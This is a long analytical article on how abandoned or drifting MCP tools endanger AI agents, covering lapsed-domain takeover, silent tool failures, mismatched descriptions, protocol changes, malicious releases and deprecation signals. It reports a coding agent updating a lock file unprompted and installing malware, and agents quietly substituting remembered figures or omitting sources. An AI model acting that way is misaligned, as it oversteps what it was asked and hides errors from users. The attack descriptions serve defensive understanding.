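In 2026, OX Security looked for such addresses in 15,465 listings from public MCP registries. One of its researchers reports the results in *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), an article the company contributed to The Hacker News. The listings led to 5,095 different hostnames (the part of a web address that names the computer). About 2.3% of these, roughly 117, no longer resolved, meaning a lookup returned no address. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year.

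Only six of the 5,095 listed hostnames, about one in 850, were open to takeover through an expired domain when OX checked. The other unresolved names mostly produce errors, since nobody else can register a domain that still has an owner. The article doesn't give the number of agents that still call the six, which may be none. It gives the number of registries as five, while Muncaster names three.

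The count also misses some cases. A domain that a stranger has already bought would resolve normally, so OX's check would not flag it. The check also excludes servers that run on users' own machines and the domains those servers contact for data. The owner of a remote server can change its code without updating the public repository, so reading the repository wouldn't reveal a new operator.

Lapsed domains have also caused security problems outside MCP. The Hacker News reported that the buyer of a failed startup's domain could access former employees' accounts at services such as Slack and Zoom. In January 2025 it reported that expired domains had allowed control over at least 4,000 backdoors, hidden entry points that attackers had left on other people's systems. Evidently, installed software can keep contacting a domain long after its owner has let it lapse.

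OX also found that about 0.45% of the hostnames (roughly 23) used consumer services that route traffic to a personal computer. Such a server probably goes offline whenever its owner turns the computer off.

### Loud and silent failures

Tools also fail when no attacker is involved. The service behind a tool may change its address, the format of its replies or the meaning of its data while the tool's code stays the same.

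A loud failure produces an error or no answer, so the agent can tell that something is wrong. When a tool fails silently, it returns an ordinary-looking answer that is wrong or incomplete, or takes an action the agent didn't intend. The agent may well rely on the result, because the call counts as successful and the agent can't see the tool's code or data source. In a long task, the agent then builds on the answer and may not tell the user in its final message where the answer came from.

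A failure that returns an error is safer than a silent one, but it can still become silent if the model substitutes a figure from its training data or switches to another tool with a similar description.

### How often servers change or stop working

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, measured loud failures by testing 1,869 remote servers from the Smithery market every week for three months. The share that worked fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. (The paper also describes 20.7% of the servers as unavailable, but that is the fall in percentage points. By the twelfth week 48% were not working.)

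The most common errors were "bad request" and "internal server error", which the researchers attribute to failed deployments after incompatible changes. Maintained servers can fail for this reason too, so the decline doesn't measure abandonment. Some "bad request" errors may also have occurred because the test didn't supply a key or setting the server needed.

The researchers then examined 9,273 past versions of 515 servers published on npm. By the latest version, developers had changed 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. Instructions written for a server's first version could therefore be wrong about more than half of its tools.

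To find out how such changes affect agents, the researchers took 123 servers with 1,272 tools and had a language model write 201 tasks for them. A typical task needed four or five tool calls. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then altered the servers' code in several rounds, making changes of the kinds seen in real histories, such as adding a tool or rewording a description. It had to keep the original functions working. The model that wrote the tasks also scored each agent from 1 to 10 on how fully it completed them.

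Nine of the 12 models tested scored lower after five rounds of changes. A separate experiment compared current releases of real servers with 50 older ones, using 86 tasks. The table gives the scores for three leading models in both experiments.

| Model | Original tools | After simulated changes | Fall | Current releases | Older releases | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | 13.7% | 7.56 | 6.63 | 12.3% |
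| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | 14.4% | 7.33 | 6.47 | 11.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | 5.3% | 7.40 | 7.10 | 4.1% |

The simulation probably overstates the harm from change. The tasks were written for the original tools, and the researchers kept only tasks that passed trial runs, which gave the original tools an advantage. Successors to the tested models have also been released since the test.

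<br>

The comparison with older releases is more relevant to stale tools. Liu and colleagues present it as confirmation of the simulation, but agents did worse with the newer tools in the simulation and worse with the older ones here. Both results fit a simpler explanation, that agents do worse when their tools differ from those the task assumes. The second experiment probably understates the problem, because the researchers had to leave out old releases that no longer ran.

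Errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about 35%, while few of the extra mistakes were malformed calls or badly chosen tools. In one task, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. With the original tools, it searched for tickets between the two cities and got all the trains. After a change, one tool's description included a note that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes and then searched only one pair of stations. The search ran without an error but left out trains from other stations, and the agent's mark fell from a perfect score to 5.

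### Descriptions that don't match the code

A tool's description can be wrong even if every service behind it works. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the descriptions and code of 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*. (They are a different team from the Shi and colleagues who studied Markdownify.) They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one prompt whether each description and its code were consistent, and in another whether they were inconsistent. They used a further prompt to settle any disagreement.

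The method flagged 1,907 tools (9.93%), and 35% of the servers had at least one flagged tool. Another 2,170 tools had no description. Overstatement was the most common problem, at 35.4% of cases, and about a quarter of cases involved side effects that the description left out. Sixty percent of the mismatches came from 8% of the servers.

The true number of mismatches is probably higher. The researchers checked 200 flagged tools by hand and found eight false alarms. Among 200 unflagged tools, they found five mismatches that the method had missed. These rates suggest fewer than 80 false alarms in total and almost 400 missed mismatches among the roughly 15,000 unflagged tools. At those rates, about 13% of the tools with usable descriptions had a mismatch.

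Some of the examples would cause silent failures:

- A tool with a description about local weather forecasts looked up exchange rates.
- A trading tool's description said that the user would have to confirm each order, but the code submitted orders directly.
- A tool for converting PDF files "locally" uploaded them to an outside service.

An agent that relies on the trading tool's description might place an order believing that the user will still get a chance to refuse.

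Shi, Zhang and colleagues list possible causes, including outdated descriptions, features that changed over time, careless wording and deliberate deception. They don't measure how much each contributes, and some descriptions may have been wrong from the start, so the 9.93% isn't an estimate of neglect. The method also can't detect changes in an outside service, because it compares a description only with the tool's own code.

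### Servers left behind by new versions of MCP

MCP itself has changed quickly. According to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026), the July 2026 version was the fifth release of the specification, which had first appeared only 20 months earlier. The rules for signing in to remote servers changed in each of the four later releases:

- In March 2025 the Model Context Protocol project added a full set of sign-in rules. They build on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a user give a program limited access without sharing a password.
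- In June 2025 it moved sign-in to a separate authorization server. As Parecki (2025) summarises the change, MCP servers no longer had to check users' identities or issue access tokens, the temporary passes that a harness presents with its requests. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2025) also required harnesses to state which server each token is for, so that a malicious server can't obtain tokens meant for another.
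- In November 2025 the next list of changes, also called *Key Changes* (2025), recommended a new way for a harness to identify itself, by pointing to a document that it publishes on the web.
- In July 2026 Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) deprecated the older method, in which the harness registers separately with each authorization server. Harnesses also may not send credentials from one authorization server to another. This gives some protection after a takeover if the new owner of a domain sets up a different authorization server, but it does nothing for long-lived keys.

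A developer who followed the specification in April 2025 could have built a server that issued its own tokens. Two months later, the specification moved token issuance to a separate server. If the developer had already stopped maintaining the original server, it kept the old design. But many servers never followed the specification's authorization rules. Astrix found that only 8.5% used OAuth.

The July 2026 version also broke compatibility more generally. Under earlier versions, a harness opened each connection with a handshake, an exchange of messages in which it and the server agreed on a version of the protocol. The new version has no handshake, and every request carries its own version number. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) sets out which combinations still work:

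| Harness supports | Server supports only old versions | Server supports only the new version | Server supports both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only old versions | Works | Fails | Works |
| Only the new version | Fails | Works | Works |
| Both | Works | Works | Works |

An abandoned server stays in the first column permanently. If a harness that supports only the new version calls it, the server may return an error, not respond, or process the request under the old rules, which could produce a silent failure. The specification therefore advises harnesses to test a local server's version before sending anything else.

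For now, most old servers should still connect. Model Context Protocol's *Protocol versions* explains that the official Python kit for building harnesses tries the new version first, then falls back to the handshake. The TypeScript kit's own *Protocol versions* page says that it still uses the handshake by default. Old servers will lose their users when harness makers remove the fallback, and nobody has measured how soon that will happen. An older method of connecting to remote servers, replaced in March 2025, has about a year left as of July 2026.

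The version test can itself shut down some local servers, including those built with the official Rust kit, because they exit if they receive any message before the handshake. The TypeScript kit works around this by starting a second copy of the server just for the test.

*MCP Servers on the Internet*, based on a scan by the security company Censys, gives a rough idea of how many servers use outdated versions of the protocol. It covers 12,520 servers that were reachable over the internet in April 2026. Only 0.7% reported the November 2025 version, then the newest, and 89.4% reported the March 2025 version, which Censys mistakenly calls current. The 89.4% may reflect the scan's method more than the servers' age, because the harness proposes a version in the handshake and a server that supports it normally accepts. If the scanner proposed the March version, newer servers would have accepted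 it too. The 8.3% that reported the original 2024 version are better evidence of old code, since they apparently couldn't support even the March version.

Outdated harnesses cause the same problem in reverse. GitLab's *MCP Server*, an entry in the company's issue tracker, describes older programs that couldn't connect because they didn't support the June 2025 version of the protocol, which GitLab's server used. The failure was easy to notice because an error message named the version, and the makers of those programs could fix it by updating them.

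The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, expected that most servers that only look things up would need modest changes for the July version, while servers that keep track of a session would need a broader redesign. An abandoned server won't get even the modest changes. The Model Context Protocol project (2026) said when it announced the release candidate that it doesn't intend breaking changes to be the norm, and it has adopted a minimum notice period for removing features.

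### A currency tool with a frozen data source

Suppose a company in Ireland has an agent that pays its invoices. The agent uses a small currency tool described as "Convert an amount at the current exchange rate". The tool's author published it in spring 2025 and no longer maintains it. The tool gets its rates from a free data service, whose operator stopped updating them in November 2025 but left the service running. The rates below are invented.

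1. In December 2026 the company receives an invoice for 10,000 US dollars.
2. The model calls the currency tool to convert the amount to euros.
3. The data service returns its last rate, 0.92 euros per dollar, and the tool answers "9,200".
4. The agent sends €9,200 through a payment tool. At the real rate of 0.85, the company should have paid €8,500.

The company has overpaid by €700, or about 8%, and will make a similar mistake on every dollar invoice until somebody notices. A vulnerability scanner would find nothing because the tool has no security flaw, and pinning the version wouldn't help because the code never changed. The person approving the payment may miss the error because the amount looks plausible. The model may also fail to flag it, since the exchange rates in its training data could be as old as the frozen rate.

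The tool also worked correctly when the company installed it. The day after the freeze, the error was probably a fraction of a percent, and it grew only as the real rate moved away from the frozen one.

Other changes to the data service would have different effects:

| What happens to the data service | What the agent receives | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| It shuts down | An error | The invoice waits, or the agent tries another source |
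| Its rates freeze | 9,200 | The company overpays by €700 |
| It starts quoting dollars per euro | About 11,765 | The company overpays by about €3,265 |
| A stranger buys its lapsed domain | Whatever the stranger chooses | The stranger can influence the payment |

Of the four changes, only the shutdown causes an obvious error, and it is the least harmful as long as the agent doesn't substitute a rate from memory.

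The tool's author could have prevented the mistake by returning the date of each rate with the amount, so that the agent could refuse to pay at an old rate. The date would have to come from the rate data, because the time of the call would make a frozen rate look new. MCP doesn't require such a date. Since July 2026, servers have had to state how long a list of tools or a stored document stays fresh, but the rule doesn't cover the results of tool calls.

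Nobody will add a date to the abandoned tool, but the company can have the agent check the rate against an independent source before each payment and stop if the two rates differ by more than, say, 1%. Two currency tools that use the same frozen service are not independent, because both will return the same outdated rate.

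## Whether neglect makes a tool more dangerous

A neglected tool is more dangerous than a similar maintained one mainly because its flaws stay open after somebody finds them. There is little evidence that it has more flaws to begin with. The usual case against neglected tools runs as follows:

1. Neglected tools contain flaws.
2. Nobody will fix those flaws.
3. Somebody will find them, or an ordinary request will trigger one by chance.
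4. Agents give tools enough access for a flaw to do serious harm.
5. Therefore, neglected tools are more dangerous than maintained ones.

If the first four statements are true, neglected tools are dangerous. The fifth compares them with maintained tools, which also contain flaws and can have just as much access. It follows from the first four only if neglected tools don't have far fewer flaws than maintained ones, and if maintenance doesn't introduce dangers that outweigh the benefit of the repairs.

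### Testing the premises

Many tools contain flaws, but estimates of how many vary with the method. *Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of servers. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) cites a study by Li and Gao that identified 833 vulnerable servers among 67,057 registry entries, or 1.2%. Padilla tested 414 live servers by sending them requests and found 68 reportable flaws, about one for every six servers. These rates cover servers in general. Guo and colleagues warn that abandoned servers may contain unpatched flaws, but they infer this from last-commit dates.

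The second premise, that an unmaintained tool's flaws won't be repaired, is nearly true by definition, since an abandoned tool has no maintainer. A skilled user can still repair a private copy, and a volunteer sometimes takes over. The premise fails for a finished tool whose author has changed nothing for years but would still respond to a serious report. Maintained tools don't always get repairs either. Maintainers had responded to most of the unfixed MCP flaws that Shi and colleagues tracked.

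Cheap AI searches of obscure code support the third premise, although a tool with few users offers an attacker few victims.

An agent can trigger a tool's flaws by accident, without an attacker. Some database tools have a flaw called SQL injection, in which the tool treats part of a user's text as a command to the database. If an agent uses such a tool to search for a customer named O'Brien, the tool may read the apostrophe as the end of the name and the rest as a command. Usually this only causes an error. A file tool that doesn't restrict where it writes could do more damage if the agent gets a path wrong. There is little data on how often agents trigger flaws by accident.

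How much harm a flaw can do depends on what the tool can access. Padilla counted 687 tools on public servers that could run operating-system commands without access controls. ITPro's *A malicious MCP server is silently stealing user emails* describes how somebody copied the official server of Postmark, an email service, added a line that sent blind copies of emails to their own server, and published the result on npm under the same name. The change was deliberate, but it shows how much harm one line can do in a tool with access to email. Many other tools only read information, and a unit converter may need no access to anything. A tool's access stays the same when its maintainer leaves, so the fourth premise doesn't distinguish neglected tools from maintained ones.

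### Popular and busy projects have flaws too

The main objection to the conclusion comes from *Stars Don't Save You* (2026), by the security company TrendAI. Researchers collected directory entries for 9,695 MCP servers between November 2025 and March 2026. They matched these with the results of an earlier audit, in which an automated AI system had examined the servers' code and people had checked a random sample of its findings.

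The audit flagged 5,832 servers. The researchers set aside 3,573 of these because their only problem was missing authentication, meaning they didn't check who was calling them. That left 2,259 servers (23%) with other confirmed issues. These servers had 2,928 issues besides missing authentication, including 880 that gave access to arbitrary files and 476 that let an attacker run commands.

The researchers then compared the average number of issues per server across groups:

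| Grouping | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | 0, 1–9, 10–49, 50 or more | Little difference |
| Total commits | 0, 1–9, 10–49, 50–99, 100 or more | Little difference, except that servers with no commits had the most issues |
| Directory badge | Verified, unverified | No significant difference |

TrendAI explains the exception by noting that repositories with no commits are mostly copies, which inherit the flaws of the original.

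These results are a good reason not to trust a server just because it has many stars, a long history or a badge. One server with more than 100 stars ran text from its caller directly as Python code. A commercial vendor's connectors for corporate finance and personnel systems had SQL injection flaws. TrendAI sells products that monitor MCP traffic, so it benefits if customers distrust free signals such as stars, but these are familiar kinds of flaw.

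The study doesn't test neglect, because it counts a server's total commits and ignores the date of the last one. A server with 120 commits whose author left ten months ago falls into the "very active" group, while one started last week and updated daily may fall into the "low-activity" group.

The averages are also hard to interpret. The text gives no figures for them and doesn't make clear whether they cover all 9,695 servers or only those with issues. If they cover only servers with issues, they don't measure how likely a server is to have any. Projects with many commits also tend to have more code, so an equal number of issues per server could mean fewer issues per line in those projects.

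An audit also counts the flaws present on one day, not how long they last. The average number of flaws open at any time is roughly:

open flaws = flaws added per year × years each one stays open

Suppose a busy maintainer adds two flaws a year and each stays in the code for six months before somebody removes it, so the server has one open flaw on average. An abandoned server gets no new flaws from its author but still has one old flaw. An audit would find one flaw in each server, as in TrendAI's flat averages.

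If the auditors then publish both flaws, the servers are no longer equally safe. The maintainer fixes the first flaw in about 37 days, the average for repaired MCP flaws. The second is still open a year later, so its users have been exposed about ten times as long. TrendAI's results are compatible with a difference this large, but they count against the more optimistic view that active developers routinely find and remove their own flaws before anyone reports them.

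### Whether old code is safer

Code that nobody changes gains no new bugs, and people may gradually find the old ones. An old, unchanged tool could therefore be safer than one that gets new features every week.

The classic evidence comes from *Milk or Wine* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006), which traced 140 vulnerabilities in OpenBSD, a free operating system, to the versions that introduced them. The vulnerabilities were reported over seven and a half years, and 87 of them were already in the first version studied. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. Ozment and Schechter fitted a statistical model to the report dates and estimated that people had found about two thirds of the flaws in that first version by the end of the period.

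This result answered Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, which could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a piece of software at a constant rate for long periods. If that were so, finding and fixing flaws would do little to improve the software. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* later extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. It reports that both programs became less vulnerable, although newer developers didn't necessarily write more secure code.

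The improvement was slow. In OpenBSD, half of the reported original flaws took at least 2.6 years to surface. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) examined 5,914 vulnerabilities in 11 popular open-source projects and found that flaws stayed in the code for about four years on average. The average was about two years in Chromium, the code behind the Chrome browser, and seven in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

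The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. With an average lifetime of four years, the share of flaws still in the code after t years is e^(−t/4), which is 78% after one year, 37% after four and 8% after ten. Under this distribution, a flaw that has survived five years is as likely as a new flaw to survive another year. Alexopoulos and colleagues also found that vulnerable code tended to be younger than the rest of the code, which gives the objection some support.

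All these projects had many people looking for flaws and maintainers who repaired them. Ozment and Schechter chose OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority, and those developers had audited the code extensively before the study began. The researchers couldn't measure how hard people searched for flaws, so reports may have fallen partly because people searched less. Even OpenBSD still had very old bugs in 2026. *OpenBSD ftpd* (ai × security, 2026) describes using an AI coding model to find one that had been there for 29 years.

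The objection therefore doesn't apply well to code that few people have examined. If nobody looks for flaws in a little-used MCP server, its flaws remain however old it gets. The oldest MCP servers are also only two years old. Even if they had received as much attention as OpenBSD, people would probably have found fewer than half of their original flaws by now.

Old code becomes safer only if somebody searches it for flaws and repairs them. This happened with OpenBSD, where each flaw that people found led to a repair. If a tool has been abandoned, attackers may exploit a newly found flaw that nobody repairs.

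A small part of the objection applies here. An author who has stopped changing a tool can't introduce new flaws, and a short program that skilled people have reviewed may be safe for years. But the dependencies and services it relies on can still become vulnerable.

### New releases can be malicious

A maintained tool keeps receiving new code, which sometimes comes from attackers. In March 2026, an attacker took over an npm account and published malicious versions of axios, a package that programs use to send web requests. Axios has more than 100 million downloads a week. Google reports that npm removed the malicious versions within three hours. In August, malicious software spread to more than 1,300 packages, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. In November, attackers used the release process of Ethersphere, a software project, to distribute versions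 of its programs that stole the keys to users' cryptocurrency wallets, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Compromise Ethersphere's bee-js and Swarm Desktop to Deliver Wallet-Stealing Malware* (2026).

Attackers reach many more people through a trusted package than through one they create. EconoTimes' *Compromised npm packages account for most exposure in study* (2026) reports on about 5,400 malicious npm packages that the data company Databricks examined. Only 7% were legitimate packages that attackers had compromised, but these accounted for more than 99% of the downloads. The download counts are monthly totals for each package, so they probably include many downloads of clean versions. In most cases the attackers used a legitimate account and left the ownership records unchanged, so a user checking who maintained the package would have seen nothing unusual.

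An agent can install a malicious release without anyone asking it to. GitGuardian's *Supply chain attacks every other morning* describes a machine-learning experiment that depended on LiteLLM, a package that attackers had compromised. A coding agent updated the project's lock file unprompted, which downloaded and ran the malware. Somebody noticed only because the computer was under unusual load.

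An abandoned tool has no new releases, so this danger arises only if a stranger takes it over or one of its dependencies changes. The third objection is therefore partly right. On the day of an attack, someone using the newest version can be worse off than someone using a year-old one.

Attackers can also make malicious tools look well maintained. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 3 December 2026) describes servers, discovered by the security company Apiiro, that posed as tools for two cryptocurrency exchanges. The attack required a user to copy a server from GitHub and add it to an agent. In a Windows test, the server began fetching its malware about 18 seconds after starting, before the agent had called any tool, so an approval prompt for a later call would have come too late. One part of the malware replaced any cryptocurrency address the user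 copied with one of the attackers' own.

The attackers had faked signs of activity. A bot wrote 26,407 of the repositories' 26,511 commits, and 1,222 of the 1,319 accounts that had starred, copied or posted on them looked like part of a batch created for the purpose. One of the attackers' repositories came first in 18 of 54 searches that a developer might make on GitHub. Any test based on recent commits would have rated these servers above a legitimate tool that was no longer updated because its author had finished it. The case shows that activity is easy to fake, not that maintained tools are usually dangerous.

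### Waiting before installing a release

A cooldown, a wait of a few days before accepting a new release, would have kept out the malicious axios versions. Dependabot has waited at least three days by default since July 2026, according to a notice quoted by Willison (2026). The default doesn't apply to security updates. According to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*, the malicious versions of popular packages in September 2025 were available for only about two hours. Seven days was the most common setting among the early adopters in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects*.

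Suppose a harness fetches the newest version of a server once a day, at a random time. If a malicious version is available for three hours, the chance that the harness fetches it is 3/24, or one in eight. If the harness only fetches versions that are at least three days old, the chance is zero, provided that somebody removes the malicious version within those three days.

Waiting conflicts with a rule of always using the latest version, because the same delay that keeps out malicious code also keeps out repairs:

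| Event | Always use the newest version | Wait seven days | Never update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious release, removed within hours | May install it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Repair that the maintainer announces as a security fix | Gets it at once | Gets it at once if security fixes are exempt | Never gets it |
| Repair in an ordinary release | Gets it at once | Gets it a week late | Never gets it |
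| Malicious release that nobody notices for a month | Installs it | Installs it a week later | Avoids it |
| Tool with no further releases | No change | No change | No change |

An exemption for security fixes resolves part of the conflict, but maintainers often repair flaws in ordinary releases without mentioning security. The exemption should also require an advisory that someone other than the release's publisher has reviewed, since an attacker can describe a malicious release as urgent.

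Many users take months to install a fix, so waiting a week and then updating promptly would be an improvement for them. The wait is riskier when attackers are already using the flaw.

Waiting also depends on somebody else finding the problem. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who don't wait become unpaid testers, and that the method works only because some of them get hacked. According to GitHub, however, maintainers, researchers and automated scanners also use the time to inspect new releases. These inspectors may pay little attention to an MCP server with 50 users, so a malicious release could easily outlast a seven-day wait. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports on eight malicious packages that attackers had published since August 2023. GitHub also warns that waiting does little against hidden code that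 activates later.

A tool that passes review before installation can still become dangerous if its dependencies change. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company SafeDep in which a harmless script requested a package without specifying a version. A reviewer would find no malicious code in the script, but an attacker could later publish a malicious version of the package, which the script would fetch on its next run. A lock file would prevent the script from fetching the new version.

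A sensible rule for maintained tools is to pin the version, wait a few days before accepting ordinary updates, and install reviewed security fixes immediately. None of this helps with an abandoned tool, because there is no fixed version to install.

### Three separate questions

The argument against neglected tools combines three questions that need different evidence:

| Question | Evidence that helps answer it | What maintenance status adds |
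|---|---|---|
| Does the tool have a flaw? | A review or test of its code and dependencies | Very little |
| Will somebody repair it? | Whether a maintainer responds, and whether repairs reach the user | Most of the answer |
| How much harm could it do? | The tool's permissions and the other tools enabled with it | Nothing |

Maintenance status mainly answers the second question. If two tools do the same job with the same access and neither has a known flaw, the maintained one is usually the better choice because someone can fix flaws when they appear. The fifth statement in the argument is true in this limited form.

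A neglected tool can be less dangerous than a maintained one if it has less access. An abandoned temperature converter that can't read files or use the network can do little harm beyond returning a wrong number, while a well-maintained server that runs any command the model writes can delete a user's files. A user who has both would reduce their risk more by restricting the server than by removing the converter.

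## Signals that a tool should no longer be used

A developer who stops maintaining a tool can warn its users, but most never do. The warnings that do exist often don't reach an agent's model.

A deprecation signal is a mark telling people or software to stop using something. Its value to an agent depends on four properties:

- **Who sends it.** The maintainer knows best whether work has stopped, but a maintainer who has left sends nothing. A registry can act without the maintainer, though it knows less.
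- **What it covers.** This may be a whole project, one version or a single function.
- **Whether software can read it.** A program can check a status field reliably, while a sentence on a web page needs interpreting.
- **Whether it blocks installation or only warns.**

### Six signals in use

| Signal | Sender | Covers | Can software read it? | What happens on installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
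| Notice in a README (a repository's introductory page) | Maintainer | Usually the project | Only by searching the text | Nothing |
| GitHub's archive flag | Repository owner | The repository | Yes | Nothing |
| npm's deprecation message | Publisher | One version, a range or the whole package | Yes, but the reason is free text | Installs with a warning |
| Yanked release in Rust | Publisher | One version | Yes | New projects don't get it, but existing lock files still work |
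| Python's project status | Owner or registry administrators | The project | Yes | Only "quarantined" blocks installation |
| Status in the official MCP registry | Publisher or moderators | One version or all | Yes | Nothing by itself |

The two GitHub signals have no effect on npm. To warn people who install from npm, the publisher has to run a separate command and write a message. Cogo, Oliva and Hassan call this mechanism rudimentary in *Deprecation of packages and releases in software ecosystems*. When they studied it, npm didn't record the date of a deprecation. It also showed the message only during installation, so people who had already installed the package got no warning. If the deprecated package was a dependency of a dependency, the warning didn't show which packages had brought it in.

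Yanking suits a broken release better than an abandoned project. Python also lets authors yank releases. *An Empirical Study on Package-Level Deprecation in Python Ecosystem* (Zhong, He and colleagues, 2024) found 562 packages whose authors had yanked every release, apparently to retire them. Three quarters of these packages had only one release. At the time, Python had no official way to deprecate a whole package. A standard adopted in 2025 defines four project statuses: active, archived, deprecated and quarantined. Administrators use quarantine for suspected malware.

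The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) registry holds descriptions of servers, while the code of a local server stays in a package registry such as npm. The MCP registry can mark a server as active, deprecated or deleted (pkg.go.dev). A change from February 2026 lets publishers set this status themselves and add a message of up to 500 characters (copy at GitCode, 2026). The registry records when the status changed and hides deleted servers from its normal listing. StackOne's guide to the registry's publishing program includes the new "status" command. However, a July 2026 copy of the MCP project's FAQ still said that publishers couldn't withdraw a server.

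The registry's "deprecated" status is only a warning. A contributor explained in an April review on GitHub (2026) that a deprecated server can still be active for the applications that use it.

The "deleted" status is harder to interpret. According to the Model Context Protocol project's *MCP Registry Aggregators*, it typically means that a server broke the moderation policy and might be spam, malware or illegal. Since February, publishers can also choose this status after a harmless name change. A server without it may still be unsafe, because the project's moderation policy does not allow servers to be removed for bugs or vulnerabilities.

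None of the six signals applies to a single tool within a server. API Evangelist (2026) points out that MCP has no field or convention for deprecating a single tool, even though the model chooses among tools, not servers. A developer who wants to retire one tool can either remove it without notice or leave it running.

### How people respond to a notice

Cogo and colleagues examined the npm registry as of May 2019. Only 3.7% of packages had a deprecated release, but 27% of the packages that used others depended directly on one. In a sample of 16,641 packages, about 60% depended on a deprecated release directly or through another package.

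Half of the direct uses involved just 40 releases. Every one of the 40 had a message pointing to a replacement, yet most users stayed:

| Replacement | Uses not followed by a move | Median time among those who moved |
|---|---|---|
| A newer version of the same package | 59% | 22 days |
| A different package | More than 94% | 315 days |

These figures probably exaggerate how reluctant people are to move. The researchers picked the 40 releases because they still had the most users, so a release that everyone had quickly left couldn't have been included. Some of those users were probably abandoned packages themselves. The researchers also had to estimate the deprecation dates, since npm didn't store them.

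The difference between the two rows is still informative. Many developers get compatible new versions automatically, while switching to another package takes work. Switching to another MCP server can mean new tool names, new settings and another sign-in.

Other researchers have compared abandoned packages with and without a notice. In the npm study by Miller and colleagues, 419 of 2,288 projects that depended on an abandoned package (18%) removed it, after 13.5 months on average. This is close to the 17% that installed an ordinary update in a parallel sample, and far below the 44% that installed a security patch. Projects that used automated dependency tools were not significantly more likely to remove an abandoned package. These tools can propose new versions, but an abandoned package no longer gets any.

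Projects tended to remove an abandoned package faster when it had an explicit notice of abandonment. The researchers estimated a hazard ratio of 1.58 (95% confidence interval 1.26 to 1.98). This means that, among projects still using an abandoned package on a given day, those whose package had a notice were about 1.58 times as likely to remove it in the next short period as similar projects whose package was abandoned without one.

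The 58% increase is in the rate at which the remaining projects remove the package, not in the share that eventually remove it. Suppose 1% of the remaining projects remove a package without a notice each month, and 1.58% remove one with a notice. After two years, 21% (1 − 0.99^24) will have removed the package without a notice, and 32% (1 − 0.9842^24) will have removed the one with a notice.

The notice may not have caused the whole difference. For a package abandoned without a notice, the researchers counted time from the last commit, when nobody could know it was the last. For a package with a notice, they counted from when the notice appeared, by which time users may already have had doubts. Maintainers who write a notice may also be more likely to recommend a replacement, which makes switching easier. The statistical model adjusts for the age, size and activity of the projects using the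 package, but not for whether a good replacement existed.

Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern in Python. They compared packages that had a notice with inactive packages that were similarly popular and shared a dependency with them. On average, packages with a notice had a net loss of about one more dependent package and roughly 16% fewer unanswered problem reports. This comparison has the same weakness, since package authors decide whether to post a notice.

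Many users never see the deprecation notice. Zhong and colleagues surveyed 106 developers whose packages used a dependency that its author had deprecated at least six months earlier. Two thirds didn't know about the deprecation, and a similar share rarely or never checked whether their dependencies were still maintained. Almost 90% wanted to be told. Only about one in 20 of the people invited replied, and those who didn't may care less about deprecation.

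### Why most authors say nothing

Zhong and colleagues found 103,733 inactive Python packages, at least nine in ten of which had no deprecation notice that the researchers could find. They put the share with a notice at 1%, which doesn't fit their count of 9,173 packages with some kind of notice. That count is almost 9% of the inactive total, and the true share is somewhat lower because some packages with notices were still active.

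Researchers asked developers of inactive packages without a deprecation notice why they hadn't posted one, and 118 replied. Over half acknowledged that their package was deprecated, but 75% of all respondents didn't intend to announce it. The most common obstacle was lack of time and resources, while 38% didn't know how to make an announcement and 28% were unsure of their own plans. Some didn't know whether anyone used their package, so they saw little reason to warn people.

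An abandoned MCP server may be even less likely to get a notice, because someone who published it as an experiment may never have thought of it as having users.

Without a notice, outsiders have to infer a tool's status from other evidence. Zhong and colleagues counted a package as inactive only if it had gone a year without a commit and was also overdue for a release by its own past rhythm:

expected wait = 0.6 × (latest gap + 0.4 × the gap before + 0.4² × the gap before that + …)

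If the last two gaps between releases were 60 and then 90 days, the formula predicts a new release after 0.6 × (90 + 0.4 × 60), or about 68 days. It predicts releases too early when a package has a short history. For example, two releases 100 days apart give an expected wait of only 60 days, so the result for young packages depends mostly on the one-year test.

The formula can't be applied to a tool with only one release. API Evangelist found 20,359 servers in the official MCP registry in August 2026, and 59.5% of them had been published exactly once. Many of the servers were new, so a single release doesn't prove neglect.

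Every kind of indirect evidence can mislead in both directions:

| Evidence | Wrongly suggests abandonment if | Misses abandonment if |
|---|---|---|
| No commits for a year | The tool is finished | A bot keeps making commits |
| No new release | The operator updates a remote server directly | A bot publishes releases automatically |
| Unanswered problem reports | The maintainer handles problems elsewhere | Few people use the tool, so nobody reports anything |
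| Failed health check | The server is restarting or needs a password | The server runs on after its author has left |

A health check sends a test request to a server to see whether it responds. A failed check is good evidence that the tool isn't working at that moment, and repeated failures over several weeks are better evidence that nobody is maintaining it. An unmaintained tool can still pass, because a successful check shows only that the server is running.

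Asking the maintainer is slower but can settle the matter, though the answer may be unclear. Zhong and colleagues report that users of python-kafka, which had gone 18 months without a release, asked whether its author had deprecated it and got an ambiguous answer.

### Where a notice gets lost

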